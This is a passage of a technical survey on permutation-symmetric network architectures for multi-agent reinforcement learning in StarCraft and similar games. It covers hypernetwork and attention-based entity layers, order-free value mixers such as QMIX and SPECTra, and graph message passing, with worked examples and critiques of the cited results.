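where stop(p) has the value of p but counts as a constant when the program computes gradients. If p is (0.8, 0.2), the result is (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.2) + (0.8, 0.2) = (1, 0), the hard choice. Its gradient, however, is that of p.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The selector receives the gradient (x_j W_k) · g for the probability of every matrix k, including the ones that the entity did not use. This is a rough estimate of how the loss would change if the entity used matrix k more. W_k, however, receives a gradient only from entities that use it, so a matrix that no entity uses early on would never improve. Hao and colleagues therefore add small random numbers, called Gumbel noise, to the scores at the start of training. The layer is not strictly invariant during this phase, which covers the first 100,000 of about 10 million steps on most maps and 500,000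 on 6h_vs_8z.

DPN's output can jump when an enemy's probabilities change slightly. If they move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the enemy's contribution switches from x_jW₁ to x_jW₂. Sorting enemies by distance causes similar jumps, but there an enemy's matrix can also change because another enemy moved, whereas in DPN it depends only on the enemy's own features.

In *API* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, DPN instead stands for Deep Permutation Network, which learns to sort the entities. A shared network scores every entity for every position, and each position in turn takes the remaining entity with the best score for it. An ordinary network processes the sorted list, and its attack values then go back into the original order. An entity's place depends on its competitors, and according to the paper, training can become unstable for some inputs.

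### Generating the matrix

The Hyper Policy Network (HPN) has no fixed list of matrices to choose from. A hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output serves as the weights of another network, takes the d features of one entity and returns d × h numbers. The layer arranges them as a matrix W(x_j) and computes

z = x₁W(x₁) + x₂W(x₂) + … + x_mW(x_m).

One hypernetwork serves all entities. Every step is differentiable, so training needs no straight-through estimator.

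Generating weights for each entity requires a larger network. With four features per enemy, a hidden layer of 64 units and h = 64, the hypernetwork has 4 × 64 + 64 × 256 = 16,640 weights, excluding biases, compared with 256 for a single shared matrix and 1,536 for six slot matrices. On 5m_vs_6m, the whole agent network grows from about 30,400 parameters to about 72,600, which includes the hypernetwork for the attack outputs.

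To trace one pass through each layer, take the two enemies from the earlier output example, whose (health, distance) features are A = (0.1, 4) and B = (1.0, 2). Let h = 2, and let the fixed matrices be W₁, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and W₂, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose the DPN selector picks W₁ for A and W₂ for B. Suppose also that the hypernetwork has learned to return a matrix with rows (distance, 0) and (0, 1). It then generates rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) for A, and rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) for B.

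| Input layer | List A, B | List B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Slot-based | (0.2, 4) + (2, 1) = (2.2, 5) | (2, 2) + (4, 0.1) = (6, 2.1) |
| DPN | (0.2, 4) + (2, 1) = (2.2, 5) | (2, 1) + (0.2, 4) = (2.2, 5) |
| HPN | (0.4, 4) + (2, 2) = (2.4, 6) | (2, 2) + (0.4, 4) = (2.4, 6) |

The slot-based layer gives a different result for the second list because each enemy's feature vector is now multiplied by the other matrix. In DPN and HPN, the two terms only change places, so their sum is the same.

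The first output of the HPN layer is the sum over enemies of each enemy's health times its distance. This sum depends on which health goes with which distance, and a shared linear layer cannot compute it.

### Deep Sets with a richer embedding

Both layers apply the same function, φ(x_j) = x_jW(x_j), to every entity and sum the results. A network with either layer is therefore a Deep Sets network, with the rest of the network as ρ.

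Conversely, any embedding φ can be written as xW(x) for nonzero x by setting W(x) = xᵀφ(x)/‖x‖², because x is a row vector and xxᵀ = ‖x‖². An all-zero x must have a zero embedding, but this is harmless in SMAC, where only dead or out-of-sight units have all-zero features. Deep Sets with a flexible enough φ can represent everything HPN can.

The difference lies in how the layers build φ. The last layer of HPN's hypernetwork is linear, so every generated matrix is a mixture of K trained matrices M₁, …, M_K, with the hidden units u_k(x) as mixing weights. This gives

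φ(x) = u₁(x) xM₁ + … + u_K(x) xM_K.

The same formula covers the other designs:

| Embedding | Mixing weights u(x) | Number of matrices K |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Deep Sets | Always 1 | 1 |
| DPN | 1 for the chosen matrix, 0 for the others | m |
| HPN | Hidden units of the hypernetwork | 64 with the sizes above |
| Lookup table | 1 for the entity's exact feature value, 0 otherwise | One per possible value |

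Hao and colleagues motivate HPN as a way to offer infinitely many candidate matrices. It can give every entity a different matrix, but each is a mixture of the same K matrices. An ordinary network can compute the same embedding by multiplying each hidden unit by each feature and applying one fixed matrix to the products. *Is Kernel Prediction More Powerful than Gating in Convolutional Neural Networks?* shows that, in image networks, predicting weights is similarly equivalent to combining fixed weights with gating, in which one signal multiplies another.

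### Does sharing an embedding limit the network?

Hao and colleagues cite Wagstaff and colleagues to support their claim that a shared embedding limits the network's capacity. But the cited theorem is about the latent dimension. It holds for any continuous φ, however expressive, so it also applies to HPN.

HPN also does not have a longer summed vector than the Deep Sets version it beats, since Hao and colleagues report that the two differ only in the number of embedding matrices. Both have 64 latent dimensions, which is more than enough to represent every continuous symmetric function of the six enemies on 5m_vs_6m. But 64 is too few for the thirty enemies on 27m_vs_30m, where the lower bound d(m − 1) is 4 × 29 = 116.

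The experiment that Hao and colleagues offer for their claim is the task of predicting the product of two whole numbers from 1 to 30. They report these errors after training:

| Network | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on shuffled data | 1,495.55 |
| Deep Sets with one shared matrix | 1,401.23 |
| DPN | 119.54 |
| Self-attention followed by pooling | 49.12 |
| HPN | 6.34 |
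| Lookup table with a separate matrix for each number | 0.37 |

The best network in this table uses a lookup table as a shared embedding. It applies the same function to both entities, returning the vector stored for each entity's number, and adds the results. This is a Deep Sets network with an unrestricted φ, and its error is almost zero. The experiment shows that a single shared matrix is too weak, but it contradicts the broader claim that a shared function is too weak.

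The errors of the weaker networks also fit this reading. A linear φ passes on only the sum of the two numbers, which leaves an error of at least 1,491.7 over all 900 pairs. The reported figure for Deep Sets is 6% below that minimum, presumably because Hao and colleagues measured it on a sample of pairs. Better training could not have helped this network much. The ordinary network had almost the same error, which suggests that shuffling had taught it little beyond the sum, although its slots would have let it learn more.

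DPN does better because its choice of matrix carries information. Here it has two matrices, one per entity. Suppose the selector assigns W₁ = (1, 0) to numbers from 1 to 15 and W₂ = (0, 1) to numbers from 16 to 30.

1. If one number is small and the other large, z contains both numbers separately, and ρ can multiply them exactly.
2. If both are small or both are large, z contains only their sum. Within a group of 15 numbers, the same counting argument as for all 30 gives a total squared error of (2/3) × (2 × C(17, 6) + C(17, 5)) = (2/3) × 30,940 ≈ 20,627.
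3. Two such groups contribute about 41,253, and dividing by the 900 pairs gives an error of 45.8.

One extra matrix can thus cut the unavoidable error from about 1,492 to 46 or less. The measured error was 119.54, so training did not reach a solution this good.

A shared embedding with a few ordinary units can do better still. The sums u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁² + x₂² determine the product, since x₁x₂ = (u² − v)/2. Five ReLU units and a constant can approximate the square with a broken line that is exact at 1, 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31. At t steps past one of these points, the line is too high by t(6 − t), which is 0, 5, 8, 9, 8 or 5. The predicted product is therefore too low by half the sum of two such errors, or 5.8 on average. Once ρ adds 5.8 back, the mean squared error is 4.6, compared with 6.34 for HPN.

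This calculation assumes that ρ is as flexible as needed, as does the minimum of 1,491.7. It shows that a small nonlinear φ would have enough capacity, but not that training would find suitable weights for it. A Deep Sets agent with a deeper shared embedding, the same attack outputs as HPN and a similar number of parameters would test the claim directly. Hao and colleagues did not run that comparison. To check whether HPN performs better only because it is larger, they enlarged the slot-based network to about 110,000 parameters on 5m_vs_6m and left the Deep Sets embedding unchanged.

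### Products inside an embedding

HPN can multiply input features. In the product task, its hypernetwork needs to return only W(x) = (1, x), which makes the embedding φ(x) = (x, x²) and supplies the square that the task requires. A ReLU hypernetwork can produce these weights with a single unit, since max(0, x) = x for positive x. With several features, the same mechanism yields products such as health times distance.

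*Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* treats hypernetworks, gating and attention as versions of one operation and shows that such layers strictly enlarge the set of functions a network can represent exactly. An ordinary ReLU network can still approximate a product, but *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) notes that the approximation breaks down outside the training range, where the function continues in a straight line. At x = 40, the piecewise-linear approximation from the product task gives 1,465, while the generated weight (1, x) gives the exact square, 1,600.

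Products may also reduce the number of parameters needed. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (Galanti and Wolf, 2020) compares a network whose weights depend on a second input with one that receives an embedding of that input. Under certain conditions, the first network can be orders of magnitude smaller, not counting the hypernetwork that generates its weights. For suitably structured functions, the reduction holds even when the hypernetwork's parameters are counted. HPN is a special case in which both inputs are the same entity, so the result supports it only by analogy.

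The argument for HPN's input layer is therefore that it makes learning easier, because its embedding starts with multiplication, which an ordinary φ would have to build from many linear pieces. This is plausible and consistent with the ranking in the product task, but no experiment by Hao and colleagues separates the effect of multiplication from that of having any nonlinear embedding. Later designs have kept the idea, including *RDHNet*, a model for robots that choose continuous movements, which adds a hypernetwork to be more expressive.

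Each product in HPN's input layer combines features of a single entity. The network must still infer any relation between two enemies, such as the distance between them, from the summed vector, as in any Deep Sets network. Park and colleagues criticize HPN for this, arguing that it cannot focus on particular entities when choosing an action because it sums independent embeddings. Lin and Lee (2024) model the relations between entities as a graph.

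### Entity, state or agent as the hypernetwork's input

HPN is symmetric because it applies the same function to each entity separately and sums the results. Using a hypernetwork doesn't by itself make a network symmetric. Other multi-agent methods use hypernetworks for different purposes, and their symmetry depends on the input from which they generate the weights.

QMIX generates the weights of its mixing network from the global state. *HyperMARL* (2024) generates the weights of each agent's policy from the agent's identity, so agents that share one hypernetwork can still behave differently.

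| Input to the hypernetwork | Weights it generates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One entity's features (HPN) | That entity's embedding and the output for attacking it | Make the network independent of the order |
| Global state (QMIX) | The mixing network, during training only | Let the team value depend on the state |
| Agent identity (HyperMARL) | That agent's policy | Let identical agents act differently |

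### Why QMIX's mixing network depends on the order

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, combine the values q = (Q₁, …, Q_n) of the agents' chosen actions as

Q_tot = f(qW₁(s) + b₁(s)) W₂(s) + b₂(s),

where f is an increasing activation function. Separate hypernetworks generate each weight matrix and each constant term from the state s. For a weight matrix, the hypernetwork is one linear layer followed by an absolute value, which keeps the weights non-negative. The constant terms b₁ and b₂ may be negative because they do not affect how Q_tot responds to the agents' values.

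This restriction is the reason for using hypernetworks. If s entered the mixing network as an ordinary input next to q, the non-negative weights would force Q_tot to rise with every state feature, including an enemy's health. As an input to the hypernetworks, s can raise or lower Q_tot.

The order of the agents matters in two places. W₁(s) has one row per agent, and the hypernetwork uses separate weights to generate each row. The hypernetwork also takes s as one long vector, in which each agent's features have a fixed position. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that the single generated weight vector contains an implicit ordering of the agents.

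A simplified mixer with one layer illustrates the effect. Marine A has health 0.2 and value 3, and marine B has health 1.0 and value 1. The state lists their health values as (s₁, s₂), and the hypernetwork computes the weights |s₁ + 2s₂| for the first marine and |3s₁ − s₂| for the second.

- In the order A, B, the weights are 2.2 and 0.4, and Q_tot = 3 × 2.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 7.0.
- In the order B, A, the weights are 1.4 and 2.8, and Q_tot = 1 × 1.4 + 3 × 2.8 = 9.8.

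For five marines, the full mixer can return up to 120 different team values for one situation, depending on the order in which they are listed. It therefore needs more training data, since it has to learn separately how to weight a wounded marine in each position. This also affects the agents, which learn from the errors the mixer passes back.

### Mixing without an order

The simplest remedy applies HPN's idea to the agents. Let one function ψ generate the weights of every agent from the features sᵢ that describe that agent, and compute

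v = Q₁|ψ(s₁)| + … + Q_n|ψ(s_n)|,

followed by a network with non-negative weights that turns v into Q_tot. With ψ(sᵢ) = 2sᵢ − 1, marine A gets the weight 0.6 and marine B the weight 1.0, and v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 1.0 = 2.8 in both orders. Each weight is non-negative, so the team value still never falls when one agent's value rises.

The weight of an agent then depends on that agent's state alone. SPECTra, the system of Park and colleagues, makes it depend on pairs of agents through a hypernetwork based on the Set Transformer, an attention network for sets. Shared linear layers turn each agent's state into a query vector and a key vector. With a single attention head and without the scaling factors, the mixer works as follows:

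1. The weight from agent i to hidden unit j is W₁[i, j] = |query(sᵢ) · key(sⱼ)|. The mixer has one hidden unit per agent.
2. A vector that belongs to no agent takes the place of the query to produce the constant terms b₁[j], one for each hidden unit.
3. Hidden unit j computes H_j = max(0, Σᵢ Qᵢ W₁[i, j] + b₁[j]).
4. A second hypernetwork of the same kind produces non-negative weights w_j and a constant c, and Q_tot = Σ_j H_j w_j + c.

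(Park and colleagues give one general formula for the weights, with an n × n matrix as its result. The last layer must turn n numbers into one, so there the weights have to form a vector.)

Reordering the agents permutes the rows and columns of W₁ in the same way. Inside each hidden unit, every Qᵢ is still multiplied by the weight generated from agent i's state, so the sum over i is unchanged. The same reordering permutes the hidden units and their weights w_j together, so the sum over j is also unchanged. Q_tot therefore has the same value in all n! orders.

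The mixer also keeps QMIX's guarantee that each agent can choose its own best action, because Q_tot never decreases when Qᵢ increases. The derivative of Q_tot with respect to Qᵢ is the sum of W₁[i, j] w_j over the hidden units j that are above zero, and absolute values make every factor non-negative. The constant terms may take either sign, as in QMIX.

The number of weights no longer depends on the size of the team, because the query and key layers process one agent at a time. VDN's plain sum has no weights, so subtracting the parameters of the VDN version of a system from those of its QMIX version gives the size of the mixer. For SMACv2's Terran maps, the published totals imply:

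| Map | QMIX's mixer | SPECTra's mixer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5 | 35,745 | 24,448 |
| 10 against 10 | 78,785 | 24,448 |
| 20 against 20 | 193,665 | 24,448 |

QMIX's mixer grows because both the state vector and the number of generated rows grow with the team. The drawback of SPECTra's saving is that its mixer has only one hidden unit per agent, so a team of five has five, compared with QMIX's 32 in these experiments. Park and colleagues still found that their agent network learned better with SPECTra's mixer than with QMIX's on maps with 10 agents against 11 enemies. The two mixers also differ in size and in how they use the state, so the gain may not come from symmetry alone.

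SPECTra's formula leaves out the softmax that attention layers normally apply to their scores. A softmax over scores computed from the states would be harmless, because its outputs are never negative, but a softmax over scores that depend on the agents' values can cause problems. Suppose the mixer averages Q₁ and Q₂ with softmax weights computed from those same two values. For Q₁ = 0 and Q₂ = 10, almost all the weight falls on the second agent and the result is about 10.0. Raising Q₁ to 8 moves 12% of the weight to the first agent and lowers the result to 9.76. Raising one agent's value can therefore lower the team's, so picking each agent's best action separately would no longer be guaranteed to give the best joint action.

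Hu and Krishnamachari avoid a softmax for this reason in their own mixer, which combines the agents' values along the links over which messages arrived. The mixer generates each agent's weights with one shared function and an absolute value, then sums the results over the agents. They prove that the output does not depend on the order of the agents, provided that relabelling the agents only reorders the inputs of the shared function. The input for agent i is the global state followed by the agent's own observation, so the condition holds if the state vector stays fixed when the agents swap numbers. If the state lists the agents' features in order, as it does for QMIX in SMAC, relabelling changes the state for every agent, and the shared function can return different weights. Such a mixer would have to pool the state over the agents first to be independent of their order.

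## Self-attention over entities

Deep Sets, DPN and HPN sum the entities' embeddings before the network can compare one entity with another. Self-attention compares entities before any summing. It returns one vector per entity, each a weighted average over all the entities, with weights that depend on their features.

### Queries, keys and values

Let X be a matrix with one row of features for each of the m entities. The layer multiplies it by three learned matrices:

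Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V.

Row i of these products holds entity i's query qᵢ, key kᵢ and value vᵢ. The dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ scores how relevant entity j is to entity i. A softmax turns the scores for entity i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_k) / Σ_l exp(qᵢ·k_l/√d_k),

yᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₘvₘ.

Here d_k is the dimension of each key, and dividing by √d_k keeps the attention weights from becoming extreme when d_k is large. In matrix form, Y = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V.

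A transformer block runs several of these calculations (heads) in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines the results. It then adds its input back (a residual connection) and applies the same small network to each entity's vector. The layer hides entities that the agent cannot see by setting their scores to −∞, which makes their weights zero.

### Why the layer is equivariant

Let P be the matrix that reorders the rows of X.

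1. Replacing X with PX replaces Q, K and V with PQ, PK and PV.
2. The scores become PQ(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ, so the rows and columns of the score matrix change places in the same way.
3. The softmax works on one row at a time. Each row contains the same numbers in a new order, so its denominator does not change, and the weight matrix A becomes PAPᵀ.
4. The output is PAPᵀPV = PAV = PY, because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

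The other parts of the block treat every entity alike, so a stack of blocks is also equivariant. Masking preserves equivariance if the mask's rows and columns are permuted with the entities. No step depends on the number of entities m, so the same weights work for any m. The proof requires each row of X to contain only that entity's features and nothing about its position in the list.

### The nearest enemy that no ally is attacking

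Suppose a marine should attack the nearest enemy that no ally is attacking. It sees enemy A on the left, enemy B on the right, and ally C, which is shooting left. Each entity has three features: its side (−1 for left, 1 for right), the side it is aiming at, and an ally mark, which is 1 for allies. The query is the side, the key is the aim multiplied by ln 8, and the value is the ally mark.

| Entity | Features | Scores for A, B, C | Weights on A, B, C | Output |
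|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy A | (−1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, ln 8 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Enemy B | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, −ln 8 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Ally C | (0, −1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |

An enemy's output is high when an ally is aiming at it. Suppose A is at distance 2 and B at distance 3, and the output layer computes each attack value as 5 − distance − 4 × output. The values are then −0.2 for A and 1.8 for B, so the marine attacks B although A is closer. If C turns right to aim at B, the two outputs swap, and the values become 2.8 for A and −1.2 for B. If the entities are listed as C, A, B, the weights for A are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, in that order. A's output is still 0.80, and it moves to second place along with A.

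Let p be an enemy's position and t the point at which an ally is aiming, both in real coordinates. The query (p, ‖p‖², 1) and the key (2t, −1, −‖t‖²) give the score −‖p − t‖², which is highest when the ally is aiming exactly at that enemy. The layers before the attention only have to compute ‖p‖² and ‖t‖².

A pooled network can solve the original example too. The sum contains C's aim, and the output layer can compare it with each enemy's side. But if a second ally is shooting right, the two aims add up to 0, as they would if neither ally were shooting. A richer embedding can distinguish these cases, but then the summed vector has to describe every ally's target. Self-attention compares each enemy with each ally directly, and both enemies get an output of 0.80.

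### Pooling with attention: the Set Transformer

Taking the sum or mean of the output vectors gives an invariant result, as in Deep Sets. Attention can also do the pooling. *Set Transformer* (Lee et al., 2018) replaces the entities' queries with learned seed vectors that do not depend on the entities. Each seed s gives one output, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where the weights aⱼ are computed from s·kⱼ. Reordering the entities moves each weight together with its value, so the output is invariant.

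The Set Transformer processes a set with self-attention blocks and pools it with seed vectors. Lee and colleagues tested the two parts separately. One task was to count the different characters in 6 to 10 images of handwriting, and another was to find four clusters in 100 to 500 points. The clustering score is the average log-likelihood per point, and the parameters that generated the points score −1.47.

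| Processing | Pooling | Correct counts | Clustering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate embeddings | Mean | 43.8% | −2.00 |
| Separate embeddings | Seed vectors | 45.7% | −1.67 |
| Self-attention | Mean | 56.6% | −1.68 |
| Self-attention | Seed vectors | 60.4% | −1.51 |

Counting the different characters in a set of images requires comparing the images with each other, and most of the gain on this task came from self-attention. In clustering, attention pooling with four seed vectors, one per cluster, helped about as much as self-attention. On 3D shapes made of 1,000 points, however, simple pooling after the attention blocks reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for attention pooling.

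Self-attention scores each entity against every other, so the computation grows with m². Lee and colleagues reduce it with p learned vectors called inducing points. The inducing points serve as queries over the entities to produce p summary vectors, and the entities then serve as queries over these summaries. This requires about 2pm scores instead of m². The layer is still equivariant, because the summaries do not depend on the order of the entities and each entity's output depends only on its own features and the summaries. With 16 inducing points, the clustering score was −1.50, slightly better than with full self-attention.

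### Why softmax attention loses the count

Softmax weights add up to 1 however many entities there are. If n identical enemies each have the score s and the value v, the output is

(n eˢ v) / (n eˢ) = v,

which is the same for two enemies as for four. The same happens if every entity in a mixed list appears twice. The numerator and denominator both double, and the copies get equal outputs, so the vectors stay the same through any number of blocks. Mean, maximum or attention pooling then gives the same result for the doubled list. A final sum doubles, so it preserves the count.

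Another way to keep the count is to add it as a feature. A third way is to include one more row, or token, that does not multiply with the enemies. Suppose the enemies have value 1, the extra token has value 0, and all scores are equal. The output is then n/(n + 1):

| Identical enemies | Enemies alone | With one extra token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.952 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.955 |

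The differences shrink as n grows, although training can adjust the scores to spread them out. If each enemy's weight is a twentieth of the extra token's, the outputs for 20 and 21 enemies are 0.500 and 0.512. Multi-agent networks usually include the agent's own features among the tokens, so the count is rarely lost completely, but it is harder to recover in large battles.

Lee and colleagues prove that the Set Transformer can approximate any permutation-invariant function, but their proof replaces the softmax with an activation that does not normalize the weights, so that attention can compute a sum. Their experiments use a softmax, which computes a weighted mean. A mean works as well as a sum for sets of one fixed size, but the theorem does not cover the softmax version for sets of varying size. Their experiment on counting the different characters in a set of images does not test this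 limitation, because duplicating every image leaves the count unchanged.

Without normalization, an attention layer's output grows with the number of inputs. Tang and Ha's attention network for the cart-pole task uses fixed queries and a tanh instead of a softmax, and they had to halve the layer's output by hand when they gave it every sensor reading twice. The network scored 472 with the readings in their usual order and 471 with them shuffled. An ordinary network scored 593 with the readings in their usual order. The attention network scored lower because it needs some time in each run to identify the readings.

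Tang and Ha's network keeps a recurrent memory for each position in the input list to identify the sensors, so it is invariant only to reorderings between runs. When they reshuffled the readings every 25 steps, the score fell to 107 because each memory then held the history of a different sensor from the one it was receiving.

### REFIL and UPDeT

*Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2020) introduced REFIL, an early use of entity attention in StarCraft, for teams whose size and composition change between battles. Each entity is a vector containing its current state and its type. Only the agents supply queries, while all entities supply keys and values, so the layer returns one vector per agent. A mask hides whatever an agent cannot see. Attention also generates the weights of the QMIX mixing network, which therefore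 accepts any number of agents.

Iqbal and colleagues compared QMIX with attention and QMIX with mean pooling on three families of maps with 3 to 8 units per side. The two versions had a similar number of parameters and six runs each. Mean pooling did poorly, and max pooling did slightly worse. The comparison replaced attention in both the agents and the mixing network, so it does not show where attention helped more.

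REFIL also uses the mask to train agents to ignore irrelevant entities. In football, for example, an attacker who has broken through the defense needs to consider only the goalkeeper, whatever the size of the teams. For each training episode, the method splits the entities at random into two groups and computes two values per agent, one from its own group and one from the other group. The mixing network combines all 2n values into a second estimate of the team's value, and the loss is

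(1 − λ) × (ordinary QMIX loss) + λ × (loss of the second estimate).

Iqbal and colleagues tested this in a game in which eight agents on a ring of six cells had to gather with their own group. Random splits did better than splits along the true groups, possibly because a random split sometimes isolates a pair of agents whose situation recurs in many episodes. Random splits within the true groups did best. In StarCraft, agents trained with λ = 1 learned nothing useful, because they act on everything they see and so also need practice with the full view.

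REFIL applies its random masks only in training, so they do not affect the symmetry of the agents when acting. The output of REFIL's attention layers does not depend on the order of the observed entities, but the agent as a whole is exactly symmetric only if reordering the enemies reorders its attack outputs in the same way.

UPDeT (2021) computes the value of attacking each enemy from that enemy's vector. A single shared layer embeds all entities, and the agent's memory is added as another token. The tokens then pass through two attention layers with three heads, without position embeddings. The agent network is therefore exactly equivariant if the features contain no enemy indices. Hu and colleagues include each unit's last action in its features, so the target index of any attack recorded there must also be renumbered when the enemies are reordered. As with HPN, the whole system is symmetric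 with VDN but not with QMIX's ordinary mixing network.

Hu and colleagues also inspected the attention weights in a battle of three marines against three. At the start, the marine they followed gave more weight to its allies than to the enemies. Once an enemy was in range, most of the weight shifted to the enemies, and when the marine was badly hurt, it shifted to the marine itself. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from a single battle, and a large weight does not prove that an entity changed the decision.

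Attention can also restore a fixed entity order. *Addressing Permutation Challenges in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) uses the entities at the first time step as queries and the current entities as keys and values. Each output approximates the current state of the entity that held that slot at the start, so ordinary slot-based layers can process the result. This removes the effect of later reorderings but not of the initial order, and the matching between initial and current entities gets worse as units move and take damage.

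The better version from Hazra and colleagues uses the current entities as queries over the rows of a learned weight matrix. Each entity gets a mixture of these rows that depends on its own features, so the method resembles a soft version of DPN and has the same kind of symmetry. In their experiments, it beat the baselines, including HPN, in most StarCraft and football scenarios.

### Cheaper attention and SPECTra's agent network

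The table counts the scores that one head in one layer computes for a single agent's decision.

| Entities | Full self-attention | 16 inducing points | One query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (5m_vs_6m) | 121 | 352 | 11 |
| 40 (20 against 20) | 1,600 | 1,280 | 40 |
| 57 (27m_vs_30m) | 3,249 | 1,824 | 57 |

Inducing points reduce computation only when there are more than twice as many entities as inducing points, so they are of little use in small battles. Other designs reduce computation from m²d to md², where m is the number of entities and d is the length of the vectors. Park and colleagues point out that these designs help only when m is larger than d, which rules out a case with 40 entities and vectors of length 64.

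SPECTra's agent network uses a single query, computed from the agent's own features. The keys and values come from all visible entities, including the agent. The layer adds the attention output to the agent's own embedding, and a recurrent layer turns the sum into a summary of the situation. Park and colleagues prove that the attention output is invariant and that the attack values, which are dot products with the targets' embeddings, are equivariant. With the order-free mixing network described earlier, the whole system is exactly symmetric.

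With one query, attention pools the entities without first comparing enemies with allies. The information that one ally is shooting left and another right must therefore fit into a single average, like the single sum in Deep Sets. Unlike that sum, the average has weights that depend on the agent's own state, so a wounded marine can weight nearby enemies more heavily than a healthy one would.

Park and colleagues tested whether using a single query instead of full self-attention hurts performance. On five-against-five SMACv2 maps with VDN, the single-query version did better. But the full version also averaged all its output vectors into one, so the test does not separate the effect of the extra comparisons from the effect of the averaging.

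On maps with 20 units per side, UPDeT with QMIX learned much worse than SPECTra, but this may have little to do with attention. Park and colleagues attribute the result to self-attention failing to cope with exponentially growing complexity, but the number of pairs of entities grows only quadratically. On the Terran map, about 194,000 of UPDeT-QMIX's 237,000 parameters belong to the ordinary mixing network, which SPECTra replaces.

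### Position and ID embeddings

Text transformers add a learned or fixed position vector to each token because word order matters. If E contains one such vector per slot, the layer's input is X + E. Reordering the entities changes the input to PX + E, but the proof of equivariance requires PX + PE.

In the earlier example of the marine with enemies A and B, suppose the first slot's embedding adds 0.5 to the side feature. With the list A, B, C, the side feature of A becomes −0.5, its score for the ally falls to half of ln 8, and its output is 2.83/4.83 = 0.59. With the list B, A, C, the output for A is still 0.80, so the same enemy in the same situation gets a different vector depending on its place in the list.

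As with any other individual label, if an ID embedding moves with its entity, shuffling the rows does not change the output, but swapping the IDs of two enemies does.

ID embeddings make a network sensitive to entity order, but designers accept this for two reasons. Equivariant attention gives identical agents identical outputs, and IDs let them act differently when they must. IDs also let an ordinary output layer match each attack to its enemy. In Thakur and Singhal's transformer, the penalty on order sensitivity had to counteract this effect of the ID embeddings.

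### One transformer for three environments

*MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) trains a single transformer with 7 million parameters for SMACv2, Google Research Football and POGEMA, a benchmark in which robots on a grid must reach their goals without colliding. The transformer learns from recordings of experts, with 400 million samples from SMACv2, 100 million from football and 1 billion from POGEMA. Nesterova and colleagues trained the SMACv2 and football experts with independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately. The POGEMA expert was a central planner that sees the whole grid. The loss combines imitation with a learned action value, so that training can favor actions that did better than average.

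MARL-GPT uses one token for each number in the observation instead of one per entity. A shared linear layer turns the number into a vector, and the model adds embeddings for what the number measures, the group of the unit it describes, that unit's index within the group, and the time step. In SMACv2 and football, the model receives the last six observations instead of using a recurrent memory. An input contains up to 700 numbers, which gives up to 490,000 attention scores per head and layer, compared with 121 for the eleven entities of 5m_vs_6m.

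Nesterova and colleagues write that the encoding preserves permutation invariance where appropriate, but the index embedding prevents exact symmetry because swapping two enemies' indices changes the input. The model needs the index because its output layer is a fixed list of 20 actions for all environments, with unavailable ones masked. Without an index, nothing would connect "attack enemy 3" to that enemy's features.

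The table gives win rates for StarCraft and football, and goals reached per time step for POGEMA. The baselines are five standard methods for learning from recorded data, each trained on one environment at a time.

| Task | MARL-GPT | Expert | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 93% | 91% | 88% |
| Terran, 5 against 6 | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Zerg, 5 against 6 | 46% | 48% | 38% |
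| Football, 11 against 11, medium | 98% | 100% | 41% |
| Football, 11 against 11, hard | 68% | 94% | 40% |
| Path-finding, mazes | 0.96 | 1.55 | 0.14 |
| Path-finding, warehouse (not in training) | 1.02 | 2.35 | 0.17 |

A single model matches the separately trained experts in StarCraft but falls well short of the experts in hard football matches and path-finding. The planner's lead in path-finding is partly unavoidable because the planner sees the full state. The margin over the baselines is not evidence for attention itself, because two of the baselines were also transformers and none received the four embeddings.

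In shorter training runs, removing the positional encoding lowered the win rate on Terran five against six from 53% to 41% and maze performance from 0.75 to 0.56, but made no difference in a football counterattack. The encoding also includes the labels for quantities and groups, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the index alone.

Nesterova and colleagues also tested a model trained only on StarCraft teams of five. In battles of ten against ten, it won 0% with Terran and Protoss units and 1% with Zerg. One likely reason is the fixed action list, since the model had never used the outputs for attacking enemies 7 to 10 in training. That cannot be the only reason, because a version trained without the imitation loss won 47% of the Terran battles. After 2,000 more training steps on 9 million samples from ten-agent battles, the win rates rose to 88% for Terran, 81% for Protoss and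 43% for Zerg.

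## Graph networks over agents and entities

Self-attention scores every pair of entities, inferring their relationship from their separate features. A graph network takes the pairs as input, so the designer can choose which pairs exchange information and attach features to each one, such as the distance between two robots.

### One round of message passing

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that connect pairs of nodes. In multi-agent learning, the nodes are the agents of a team or all the entities that one agent observes. An edge from j to i means that information about j can flow to i, and j is then a neighbour of i. Let hᵢ be the vector of node i and eⱼᵢ the features of the edge from j to i. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, give a general formula for one round of message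 passing. With sum pooling and the letters of Deep Sets, it reads

hᵢ′ = ρ(hᵢ, Σ_j φ(hᵢ, hⱼ, eⱼᵢ)),

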